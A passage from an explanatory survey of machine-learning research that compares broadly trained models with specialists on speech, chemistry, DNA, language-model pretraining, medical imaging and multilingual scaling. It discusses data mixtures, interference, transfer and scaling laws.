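|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 16,000 | 10.5 | 10.2 | −0.3 |
| Dictation | 18,000 | 7.7 | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Call centre | 1,000 | 20.5 | 16.4 | −4.1 |
| YouTube | 117,000 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 0.4 |

The wide model's advantage was largest where the specialist had the least data. The call-centre specialist had only a thousand hours of speech, so little that the YouTube specialist, trained on no call-centre recordings, did as well on call-centre speech (20.4 against 20.5). The specialist won only on YouTube, which had more than twice as much data as all the other slices combined. Its 0.4-point lead there could be due to slight interference or chance, since the paper gives no margins of error.

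Narayanan and colleagues found clearer evidence that breadth can hurt when they made the training data still more varied by adding simulated background noise to some recordings. The voice-search and dictation specialist's error rate barely changed on clean voice searches (10.5 to 10.4) and fell from 17.7 to 12.3 on noisy ones. The wide model's error rate rose from 10.2 to 11.2 on clean searches and fell only to 13.9 on noisy ones. This left the specialist ahead by 0.8 points on clean speech and 1.6 on noisy speech. Training with simulated audio compression, of the kind phones use, also helped the specialist on uncompressed speech and hurt the wide model.

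Narayanan and colleagues suggest two causes. The wide model got fewer examples of voice search in each condition, because YouTube dominated its training. It also had to handle differences in application, noise and sampling rate at once, with a network no larger than before. The second explanation is consistent with a shortage of capacity. In OpenAI's later Whisper recognisers, broad training similarly hurt small models but not large ones.

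The wide model was also a good starting point for learning a new domain. Its training data included no telephone conversations, and its error rate on them was 20.9, compared with 13.5 for a specialist trained on 700 hours of them. Fine-tuning the wide model on just 10 hours of telephone speech lowered its error rate to 13.2, and using all 700 hours lowered it to 10.1. Fine-tuning the voice-search and dictation specialist instead gave 16.3 after 10 hours and 10.9 after 700, so broader training helped most when telephone data was scarce.

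### Atoms under five sets of rules

In computational chemistry, unlike in MRI and speech, the right answer to a given input can depend heavily on which dataset it comes from. Chemists use density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, to calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The calculation is slow, so they train networks to predict its results. But different branches of chemistry use different versions of the approximation, and the same arrangement has a different "correct" energy in each.

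In *UMA*, Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models at Meta on five such slices: solid materials, molecules, catalysts, molecular crystals, and metal-organic frameworks (porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide). Together, the five datasets contain almost 500 million structures. Each input is labeled with the dataset whose DFT settings the model should reproduce. This label serves the same purpose as the slice label in the sensor example, where the model also needed room for a second multiplier.

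UMA's small and medium models get that room from a *mixture of linear experts*. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by one table of weights, W. UMA stores several tables and blends them:

y = (α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + αₖWₖ)x

The blending coefficients α are non-negative and add up to 1. A small network calculates them without using the positions of the atoms, from only the dataset label, the chemical elements present, the electric charge and the spin. Those inputs usually stay fixed during a simulation, so a chemist can blend the tables once at the start and then run the model as if it had only one table. The medium model stores 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. Blending also lets related slices share most of their weights, which would not be possible with a separate model for each slice.

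To measure what the experts contribute, Wood and colleagues trained small models with and without them. The wide model was worse than the single-dataset specialists in every comparison without experts, but roughly matched them with experts. Most of the improvement came from going from one expert to eight. Increasing the number to 32 helped a little more, and increasing it to 128 added almost nothing.

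At 700 million parameters, the wide model reached lower errors without experts than specialists of the same size and design on most measures. The exception was forces on molecules, where both models' errors were already small. Some of the specialists overfitted their single dataset, but the wide model did not. Because the wide model trained on all five datasets, these comparisons come closest to giving both models the same data from the specialist's domain. The extra data from the other datasets may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting.

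The comparison with the best published specialists is less controlled because those models differ in size, design and training. The table gives errors in predicted forces, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, for UMA's medium model and for the specialist with the lowest error.

| Slice | UMA, medium | Best specialist | Gap on the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 50.7 | 46.3 | 4.4 |
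| Catalysts | 15.5 | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| Molecules | 5.44 | 7.39 | −1.95 |
| Molecular crystals | 2.83 | 5.39 | −2.56 |
| Metal-organic frameworks | 10.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

The specialists have lower error on three tests and UMA on two. Only the catalyst and crystal tests are strictly in-distribution, because the others deliberately use unfamiliar structures from the same branch of chemistry. UMA's two wins are also partly due to its size, because the specialists on those tests were small models. The first full version of UMA's small model had an error of 8.64 on molecules, higher than the specialist's, and 5.04 on crystals, only slightly lower than the specialist's.

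The same caution applies to UMA's most striking result, which is on catalysts. Its error in predicting the energy released or absorbed when a molecule attaches to a surface was about 80% lower than the best specialist's. Wood and colleagues say this is not completely unexpected, because UMA calculates the total energy with and without the molecule and subtracts, whereas the earlier models predicted the difference directly. That could account for the improvement even if training on the other four datasets contributed nothing. On a more practical test, finding the most stable way for a molecule to attach, the medium UMA model succeeded in 72% of cases and the best earlier specialist in 61%.

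The claim that one model performs "similarly or better" than specialists is therefore fair for many practical tests but not for every measure. On high-entropy alloys, an additional test for materials, the medium model's force error was 69.0, compared with 47.0 for the best specialist.

### Human and other genomes

In *Nucleotide Transformer*, Dalla-Torre, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained networks to fill in hidden stretches of DNA. Two of the networks had 2.5 billion parameters each. One trained on a narrow dataset of 3,202 human genomes, and the other on a wide dataset of 850 genomes from different species.

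They then fine-tuned both models on 18 tasks, such as finding where a gene begins or where a cell cuts and rejoins its RNA (a *splice site*). The multi-species model averaged 0.755 and the human-only model 0.738, so the gap on the slice was −0.017. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The two models are the same size, but the wide one trained on far fewer human genomes and still did better. This gap in human data matters less than it seems to, because human genomes are nearly identical to one another, so 3,202 of them contain much less new information than you would expect from their number. Among the 500-million-parameter models, training on all 3,202 gave no better average performance than training on the single human reference genome. Genomes from other species add variety that more human genomes can't. Both models were fine-tuned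 on the same human examples, so the result applies only to breadth in the first stage of training.

The advantage depended on the task. Dalla-Torre and colleagues also tested how well the models could pick out genetic variants with real effects. The multi-species model was their best at recognising variants that cause disease, while the human-trained models were their best at recognising variants that alter gene activity or the chemical marks on DNA. They suggest that harmful variants often change proteins, and that comparing species shows which parts of a protein evolution has preserved. Predicting gene activity may depend more on variation among people.

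They also compared the fine-tuned multi-species model with networks other researchers had designed for a single task. It matched the leading network for predicting splice sites and came within about 1% of another that predicts chemical marks and protein binding on DNA. It predicted the activity of one type of enhancer, a kind of DNA switch, slightly better than the specialized network did (a correlation of 0.75 against 0.74), but predicted the other type less well (0.64 against 0.68).

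Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *GENEB*, compared 40 DNA models on 100 tasks by training a simple classifier on each model's internal representations, leaving the model itself unchanged. In six pairs, one model had trained on human DNA and the other on multi-species DNA, but both had the same type of architecture, the same way of dividing up the sequence, and sizes within a factor of two. The multi-species model did better overall in five of the six pairs, by an average of 0.018.

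That average is close to the earlier figure, but the effect varied widely between kinds of task. Multi-species training raised the score by 0.076 for predicting which parts of the DNA are open to the cell's machinery and by 0.065 for splice sites. It made almost no difference for promoters, the stretches where genes switch on, and lowered the score by 0.014 for DNA methylation, a type of chemical mark. The broadest mixture was also not always best. In the one available comparison, a model trained on selected genes from animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells scored 0.063 higher than a model trained on a broad mixture of species. Ledneva and colleagues warn that the difference between a single pair of models may reflect other training choices.

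### Why breadth cost so little

These results fit the conditions under which, in theory, training on diverse data should not hurt performance, though each field meets those conditions differently. The speech recognisers needed little information about which slice a recording came from, because a spoken word contains much the same sounds in a dictated message as in a video, so one set of rules served every slice. This mattered because the recordings were hard to tell apart by their overall acoustics. Narayanan and colleagues measured how well telephone speech separated from each of five other slices and found scores between 0.02 and 0.07, on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means complete separation.

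In MRI, the same physics connects the measurements to the image whether the scan is of a knee or a brain. Lin and Heckel also believe that their networks learn small local patterns that recur across images, and that this is why training on healthy brains was enough to reconstruct diseased ones. Some scans do need different treatment, such as the noisier ones from weaker magnets, but the difference is visible in the scan itself. With UMA, the atomic structure alone would not show which DFT settings to imitate, so the label had to specify them.

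A tie is more likely when data is plentiful, whether the two models are matched on slice data or on total data. With matched slice data, the specialist would gain little from other slices, so the wide model loses the advantage it had on call-centre speech. With matched total data, the wide model can give up half its knee scans and perform almost as well. A tie on plentiful data therefore shows that the slices do not interfere much, but it is weak evidence of how the two models would compare if the hospital had only a few hundred knee scans.

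## Where does the narrow model win on its own data?

Wide models matched specialists when they had as much data from the specialist's domain as the specialist did, or when that data was plentiful. A developer with a fixed budget may have neither advantage. If a language model can train on only 140 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), each token of football news replaces a token of chemistry. A chemistry specialist trained on the same total number of tokens will do better on chemistry, unless training on football news also helps the wide model with chemistry.

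### Ten specialists for ten benchmarks

Researchers at Apple measured this effect in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), picks web documents that resemble the questions in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with known answers.

The researchers used an embedding model to turn more than 14,000 benchmark questions and 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of their collection, into lists of numbers that are similar for texts about similar things. For each question, they ranked all 10 million documents by similarity. A document's score is its best rank for any question, so a page that closely matches one question scores higher than a page that vaguely resembles many. To score in the top tenth, a document had to be among the 200 or so closest to some question. They then trained a simple classifier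 to recognise documents in the top tenth, ran it over the whole collection, and kept the highest-scoring 10% of tokens for training.

When the researchers scored documents by their average relevance to all the questions instead of by their best rank, the trained model's accuracy fell from 62.2 to 58.2. There is little sign that the method works by leaking test answers into the training data. The researchers selected documents using questions from the benchmarks' training sections, and using the test questions themselves gave almost the same accuracy (62.4 against 62.3).

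The researchers used ten benchmarks. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ contain science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. TriviaQA and WebQuestions test factual knowledge, PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense about everyday situations, and Lambada and WinoGrande test understanding of a passage or sentence. For each benchmark, the researchers trained a narrow model on text selected for that benchmark alone. They also trained a joint model on text selected for all ten, using the same number of questions from each. Every model had about 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

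| Target benchmark | Narrow model | Joint model | Gap on the slice | Model trained on unselected text | Narrow model's average on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 79.7 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 58.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 49.7 | 1.7 | 39.0 | 58.1 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 59.9 | 1.6 | 56.1 | 54.1 |
| Lambada | 75.5 | 74.0 | 1.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | 53.0 | 48.9 | 4.1 | 27.4 | 56.9 |
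| PIQA | 82.6 | 81.3 | 1.3 | 78.2 | 53.5 |
| SciQ | 95.9 | 95.4 | 0.5 | 94.0 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 40.4 | 8.4 | 33.7 | 58.7 |
| WebQuestions | 27.6 | 22.5 | 5.1 | 19.8 | 53.8 |
| WinoGrande | 72.2 | 71.0 | 1.2 | 68.4 | 54.6 |

The narrow model beat the joint model on all ten benchmarks, though some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers trained the joint model ten times with different random starting points, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.15 points on WinoGrande, 0.85 on ARC-Challenge and 0.32 on SciQ. On TriviaQA, the standard deviation was 0.84, a tenth of the gap between the two models.

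The narrow models were weaker outside their target benchmarks. The joint model averaged 62.3 over the ten benchmarks, and the model trained on unselected text averaged 56.0, higher than the averages of five of the ten narrow models. The HellaSwag model answered 15.6% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, less than half the score of the model trained on unselected text. Related benchmarks were an exception. The SciQ model did better on ARC-Easy than the joint model (80.6 against 79.7), and the WinoGrande model scored 75.7 on Lambada, slightly more than the Lambada specialist.

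A longer training run helps distinguish displacement from interference. Each benchmark's questions accounted for 6% to 15% of the documents selected for the joint model. If those documents were of similar length, the joint model trained on 8 to 21 billion tokens selected for each benchmark, compared with the narrow model's 140 billion. The researchers also trained a joint model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which raises those amounts to between 80 and 210 billion, roughly matching the narrow model's 140 billion. That model beat the 140-billion-token specialists on eight of the ten benchmarks, including MMLU (62.6 against 53.0). It was slightly behind on TriviaQA (47.9 against 48.8) and WebQuestions (26.0 against 27.6), by about as much as scores vary between runs.

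So most of the specialists' advantage at 140 billion tokens probably came from training on more of the relevant text, since the joint model could catch up by training on more of it too. But catching up took ten times the compute, and a specialist trained with that much compute would presumably also have improved.

### Savings, side effects and scale

The size of such an advantage is easier to judge as a *compute multiplier*, which is how many times more training compute one method needs to reach another's performance. To estimate it, the Apple researchers trained more than 500 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. For each way of selecting text from each of two web collections, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC, they fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from model size and the number of training tokens.

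On both DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC, a model trained on unselected text needed 4.7 times as much compute to match one trained on text selected for all ten benchmarks. The DCLM-Baseline filter is a harder comparison because its developers had already refined it by testing it on benchmarks. A model trained on text chosen by that filter needed 1.8 times as much compute on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 times as much on Nemotron-CC. The multiplier for unselected text varied widely by benchmark, and on Nemotron-CC it was 10.4 for ARC-Easy but only 1.8 for WinoGrande. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, as facts are, and less when a skill can be learned from almost any text.

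They also tested the models on 39 other benchmarks, and the ranking changed. These scores are for models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb.

| How the text was selected | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

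Selecting training text for the ten benchmarks gave the best score on them but no improvement over unselected text on the other 39. With Nemotron-CC, however, it raised the score on the other 39 from 45.0 to 48.5, though DCLM-Baseline reached 50.4. The joint model was more general than the ten specialists but seems specialized compared with a model trained on text selected for the 39. Selecting for the 39 lowered the score on the ten only slightly, to about the level of DCLM-Baseline.

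How narrow the selection should be also depended on the amount of compute. The researchers kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC, ranked by similarity to the ten benchmarks, and looked for the share that gave the best average on those same benchmarks. They measured compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in training. With C FLOPs and a well-chosen model size, the best percentage to keep was approximately

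0.00004 × C^0.25

The best share therefore doubles each time compute grows sixteenfold. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, where the top 3% was the best of the four options, and 22% at 10²³ FLOPs, where the researchers predict the top 30% would be best.

Only the first of these figures comes from models of that scale. The fit used training runs from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so 10²³ FLOPs is about 17 times the largest run. The predicted switch from 3% to 10% falls between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, near the top of the measured range. On DCLM-RefinedWeb the best share also rose, but more slowly, with a prediction of 10% instead of 30% at 10²³ FLOPs. The evidence that the best share rises with compute is therefore stronger than the evidence for how fast it rises.

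The researchers suggest that the best share rises because larger models can learn more from varied and noisy text. Consistent with this, the exponent was only about half as large when they kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and trained it for longer. A shortage of closely matching text can't explain the measured part of the trend. The longest run in the fit used 152 billion tokens, while the top 3% of Nemotron-CC contains about 190 billion, so no model had to repeat its data. At larger scales, a shortage would be a further reason to select less strictly.

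### Biomedical text

An earlier case involves models about seventy times smaller. In 2020, researchers usually built biomedical language models, such as BioBERT, by taking BERT, a general model trained on Wikipedia and books, and continuing its training on biomedical text. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) questioned whether the general text was helping. They reasoned that outside data is most useful when a field has little text of its own, but PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, had more than 30 million abstracts.

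They trained PubMedBERT from scratch on 14 million of those abstracts, about 3 billion words. Like BioBERT, it had 100 million parameters, and its training used about 512 million text sequences. Half of BioBERT's sequences came from Wikipedia and books, during its original training as BERT, while all of PubMedBERT's were biomedical. General text therefore displaced biomedical text as directly here as in the Apple experiments.

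Training from scratch also let Gu and colleagues choose a new vocabulary. BERT and its relatives split any word missing from their vocabulary into pieces. BERT's vocabulary came from Wikipedia and books, so BERT split "naloxone" into four pieces (na-lo-xon-e) and "acetyltransferase" into seven. PubMedBERT had a single token for each. Gu and colleagues argue that a model with the general vocabulary uses part of its capacity to reassemble such fragments, and that continued training may not completely undo a poor starting point.

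They fine-tuned each model on the same tasks, such as finding the names of chemicals, diseases and genes in abstracts. On chemical names, PubMedBERT scored 93.3, BioBERT 92.9 and BERT 89.3, on a scale where 100 means no missed names and no false alarms. On identifying how chemicals and proteins interact, they scored 77.2, 76.1 and 71.9. PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT was usually about a point or less, and BioBERT was ahead by 1.3 points on one of the two disease-name tests. PubMedBERT also beat RoBERTa on these tasks, although RoBERTa had trained on more than seven times as much text, taken from the web.

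Most of the improvement over BERT thus came from biomedical text, which BioBERT was also trained on. Removing the general text gave a smaller improvement, some of which may have come from the new vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2021) later applied the same method to larger models, mainly to study how stable their fine-tuning was.

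### How many outside examples replace one from the slice?

If outside examples can make up for lost slice examples, a developer needs to know how many it would take. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for this. They were studying groups of people, such as older and younger patients, but the formula applies to any slice. If a model trains on n examples in total, of which s come from the slice, its error on the slice is approximately

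σ²/sᵖ + τ²/n^q + δ

The first term covers what a model can learn only from the slice, and the second covers what it can learn from any example. Suppose, for example, two groups' incomes rise with education at the same rate but from different starting levels. Data from both groups helps estimate the rate, but only a group's own data helps estimate its starting level. The numbers σ and τ set the size of each term, and p and q set how fast it shrinks. The last number, δ, is the error that remains however much data there is.

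In the table, σ = τ = 1 and p = q = ½, so each term is one divided by a square root. The table leaves out δ, which is the same for every model.

| Slice examples | Outside examples | Slice term | Total term | Error above δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0032 | 0.0132 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.0316 | 0.0100 | 0.0416 |
| 5,000 | 24,142 | 0.0141 | 0.0059 | 0.0200 |

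The top row shows the narrow model. Adding 90,000 outside examples to its data lowers the error by a third, while replacing 9,000 of its examples with outside ones doubles the error. The bottom row shows the break-even case, in which a wide model with half the slice data matches the narrow model by adding about 24,000 outside examples, nearly five for each slice example removed.

Each slice example removed takes more outside examples to replace than the one before. The first takes only two, but with 2,500 slice examples left, the slice term alone is 0.02, so no amount of outside data could replace the missing ones.

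Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and found that the number of examples from one group needed to replace an example from the other varied widely. In one dataset, a network classified photographs by whether they showed something that moves by air or by land, and the two groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The second term was practically zero for both groups, so training on planes and cars had practically no effect on accuracy for birds and horses. In another, a model predicted star ratings from reviews of history and fantasy books. With the fitted values for history, replacing 25,000 of 50,000 history reviews would take about 26,000 fantasy reviews. Rolf and colleagues caution against taking the fitted values literally, because quite different values can fit the same data.

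The rate can differ even between two groups in one dataset. In a collection of skin images, photographs of younger patients did not improve accuracy on patients aged 55 and over, but photographs of the older patients did improve accuracy on the younger ones. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes predicting how sensitive a group's performance is to its share of the training data by measuring how well the model's internal representations separate the groups.

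The formula can also guide the design of a mixture. Suppose a slice makes up 10% of the cases a model will face, and σ and p are the same for every slice. With p = ½, the average error is lowest when the slice makes up about 19% of the training data, because the first examples from a small slice reduce its error the most.

### When the source gives away the answer

According to this formula, adding outside data to all the slice data can never increase the error, since n goes up and s stays the same. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in their skin images, which came from several medical studies. One study contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed benign lesions. Removing that study from the training data improved the model's ability to rank malignant lesions above benign ones in images from the other studies, from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. They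 suggest this could be partly because the proportion of malignant lesions differed between studies.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, examined this problem on a larger scale with chest X-rays. They used four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each and treated each collection as one hospital. They trained networks to answer yes or no for each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For every label and every ordered pair of hospitals, they compared a network trained on the first hospital's images with one trained on images from both. This gave 108 comparisons, with three training runs per network.

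Compton and colleagues tested both networks on images from both hospitals. They divided the images into four groups, patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and reported each network's accuracy on its worst group. The pooled network's worst-group accuracy was lower than the single-hospital network's in 47 of the 108 comparisons, even though it alone had trained on images from the second hospital, which should have given it a clear advantage. When they cut the pooled data to the size of the single hospital's, the pooled network did worse in 51% of comparisons.

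Their explanation is that pooling the data makes the hospital a predictor of the label. In the MIMIC collection, 6.8% of the images are labelled pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the NIH collection. MIMIC therefore supplies 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data, but only 68% of the images. A network can lower its training loss by recognising the hospital and giving MIMIC images a higher probability of pneumonia than NIH images. This doesn't help it tell which images from a single hospital show pneumonia, because the hospital is the same for all of them.

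Using only the central 8 by 8 pixels of an X-ray, a network could identify which of four hospitals it came from 73% of the time. The networks that Compton and colleagues had trained to detect disease contained information that identified the hospital almost perfectly but predicted the disease only 70–80% of the time.

The errors also fit this explanation. A network that relies on which hospital a patient came from should do better on sick patients at the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients at the other one, and worse on everyone else. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 comparisons where pooling did harm. Pooling also tended to do more harm when the added hospital had less of the disease than the original one.

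Compton and colleagues tried removing the clue by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved on ordinary pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but the balanced network beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing also throws data away, and it made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where ordinary pooling had helped.

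These results don't directly measure the gap on the slice, because the score covers both hospitals and counts only the worst-served group. Using the hospital as a clue can even raise average accuracy. If an X-ray is ambiguous and only 1.3% of a hospital's images show pneumonia, "healthy" is the better guess, but a network that guesses this way will miss more of the sick patients at that hospital. Compton and colleagues note that a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues found that pooling X-rays improved average accuracy.

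The same clue does much less damage in MRI reconstruction, where joint training barely hurt the performance of Lin and Heckel's networks. A network can probably recognise the scanner there too, but the scanner's identity reveals very little about what a particular patient's knee looks like, and the network has to produce the whole image. It can use the scanner's identity only to process the measurements better. In diagnosis, the answer is yes or no, and the hospital alone makes one answer more likely. A network is most likely to rely on the hospital when the disease is hard to see. Adding a hospital's data nearly always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart, which is comparatively easy to detect, but often reduced it for pneumonia, although both conditions were much more common at some hospitals than at others.

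## Does the answer change as models grow?

Narayanan and colleagues suspected that their wide speech recogniser coped badly with added noise partly because its network was no larger than before. Repeating the comparison at several sizes is one way to check this, and researchers at OpenAI did so for their Whisper recognisers in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). They trained some models only to transcribe English and others on Whisper's full mixture, which also covers transcribing other languages and translating them into English. They then compared the models' average error rates on a set of English benchmarks.

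English transcription takes up 65% of the compute in the full mixture. The researchers therefore compared English-only models with joint models, trained on the full mixture, that had used equal compute on English. This gave the joint models about 1.5 times as much compute in total, but the small ones still made more errors than the English-only models. The difference shrank as the models and their compute grew, and the largest joint models made fewer errors. They made slightly fewer even when both kinds of model got the same total compute, which left the joint models with about a third less for English.

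Size and compute increased together in this experiment, so we can't tell which mattered more. The benchmarks also came from outside the training data, so the large joint models may have gained partly by transcribing unfamiliar recordings better. Whisper's English error rate was already close to that of professional transcribers, and having little room to improve could explain why the gap shrank, but not why it changed sign.

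Robotics shows a similar pattern. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled recordings of different robots from many laboratories and used them to train two policies, which are models that choose a robot's next movement. On robots with little data, the small policy, with 35 million parameters, usually beat the method that the robot's own laboratory had developed. On robots with plenty of data, the small policy did worse than a network of the same design trained for that robot alone. The large policy, with 55 billion parameters, did about as well as that specialist or better. However, it had also been trained on web images and text first, so size was not the only difference.

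### The curse of multilinguality

The evidence from language models is more detailed, because researchers can add languages a few at a time. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of a fixed size on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages. They tested the models on XNLI, a benchmark that measures how well a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language, which they called the *curse of multilinguality*. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

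Part of the drop may have come from less training on each language. Conneau and colleagues tested the role of capacity by widening the network as they added languages. The network represented each token with 768 numbers for 7 languages, 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. With this change, the 30-language model matched the 7-language model, but the 100-language model still did worse.

The researchers attributed the remaining loss to the vocabulary. All these models had vocabularies of 150,000 tokens, so each language had fewer tokens of its own as the number of languages rose. In another experiment, they increased the vocabulary of a 100-language model from 32,000 tokens to 256,000 and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the number of parameters the same. Average accuracy rose by 2.8%, so how a model's parameters are distributed matters as well as how many it has.

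Their final model, XLM-R, had 550 million parameters and was trained on more than two terabytes of text in 100 languages. On a set of English tasks, it performed about as well as RoBERTa, which was trained only on English. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled series because it used finished models with different training data.

Two recent results suggest that the number of languages is not itself the problem. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that, for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, going from 25 to 400 languages did not hurt performance in English as long as the amount of English text stayed the same. Measuring the gap between these models and a specialist would require an English-only model. The paper proposes the name "curse of capacity" for what happens when languages keep their natural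 shares of the data, because any model can absorb only so much text, whether or not the text is multilingual.

The other result, from *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026), is theoretical and concerns the space of number lists that a model uses to represent text. The paper sets out two conditions for perfect multilinguality and proves that the capacity of the space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep meeting them. Under logarithmic growth, going from 100 languages to 1,000 takes the same extra capacity as going from 10 to 100. The paper still finds a curse in real models, and its severity depends on the data, the compute and the test. As with Dalla Riva's theorem, having enough capacity for a good solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

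### How much larger must the model be?

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much extra size and data each added language requires. Their study covered 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For this question, they trained models on mixtures of up to 50 languages, with equal shares for each language, and fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of data:

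L = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss on one language, K is the number of languages in the mixture, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens from that language. L∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are fitted constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last term is the loss due to limited data. With K = 1, the formula becomes an ordinary scaling law for a specialist.

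The exponents φ and ψ describe the effect of adding languages. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, so adding languages increases the capacity term through interference. They also found ψ = −0.04, so adding languages slightly decreases the data term through transfer. The table shows the formula's predictions for quadrupling the number of languages.

| What the developer does | Capacity term | Data term |
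|---|---|---|
| Keeps the size and the tokens per language | about 16% higher | about 5% lower |
| Keeps the size and the total tokens | about 16% higher | about 15% higher |
| Uses 1.4 times the size and 2.74 times the total tokens | unchanged | unchanged |

In the top row, which compares the models with matched slice data, the wide model does better only if the specialist's capacity term is less than about a third of its data term. This happens when a model is large for the amount of data it has, so breadth hurts a small model trained on a lot of data.

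The break-even point is close to normal practice. When a developer splits a compute budget between model size and data to minimize loss, the fitted exponents imply that the capacity term is almost exactly a third of the data term. At that ratio, adding languages while keeping model size and data per language the same should make very little difference. The formula could also explain the reversal in Whisper, if its larger models were large relative to the English recordings available.

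In the middle row, both terms increase, so the wide model always does worse. Longpre and colleagues observed this directly. At a fixed model size and total number of tokens, the loss rose steadily with the number of languages. Larger models and longer training both reduced the penalty, and larger models reduced it more.

The bottom row shows the way to add languages that uses the least compute without hurting performance. The total number of tokens grows less than fourfold, so each language gets 32% fewer tokens than before, and transfer from the added languages makes up the difference. Training compute is proportional to size times tokens, so it grows by a factor of about 3.8, compared with 4 for training four times as many separate models. A single broad model therefore saves little training compute but a great deal of storage. If the formula holds from one language to 50, a single model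 about two and a half times the size of a specialist could replace 50 specialists.

These figures are averages for evenly mixed languages, and the formula doesn't account for the effect of repeating text, which matters for languages with little text. In other experiments in the same study, English lost the most from multilingual training, probably because other languages gain more from English than English gains from them.

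The choice of languages matters too. Longpre and colleagues fitted another scaling law, in which text from other languages counts toward the data for the target language at a discount:

effective data = D + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + τ₃D₃ + τₒDₒ

D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the amounts of text from three of the languages in the mixture, and Dₒ is the amount from all the rest. Each weight τ gives the value of a token from that source relative to a token of the target language, much like Torralba and Efros's exchange rate between image collections. Repeated text counts for less each time. Across mixtures not used to fit it, the formula explained 66% of the variation in loss when all other languages shared a single weight, and 82% when three languages had separate weights.

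Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal amounts of text in two languages. They counted how many tokens a bilingual model needed to match a specialist trained on 42 billion tokens. A score of zero means that the bilingual model needed twice as many, so it saw the same amount of target-language text as the specialist. A positive score means that the second language helped, and a negative score means that it interfered. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same writing system and −0.39 for other pairs. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the study. Longpre and colleagues measured about 80 of these scores directly and estimated the rest from fine-tuning experiments.

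A typical pair thus showed more interference than the formula for the number of languages would suggest, so the near-tie it predicts is only a rough guide. Model size had a similar effect in both sets of experiments. As models grew, the score for how much Spanish text helps with Portuguese rose modestly, and the score for how much English text helps with Chinese, which was negative in small models, moved closer to zero.

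### How a model can ignore a small slice

These scaling laws describe gradual changes, but the change can also be sudden. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model may learn almost nothing from a small slice of its training data until the model's size or the slice's share of the data passes a threshold.

Their work builds on 2024 experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained language models on invented biographies. Because the facts were random, Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate how much information a model had stored, which was about two bits per parameter (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A model trained only on such facts therefore stores more of them in direct proportion to its size. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that adding text with little worth remembering could greatly reduce how many useful facts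 a model stored, and that starting each useful document with a label for its source recovered much of the loss.

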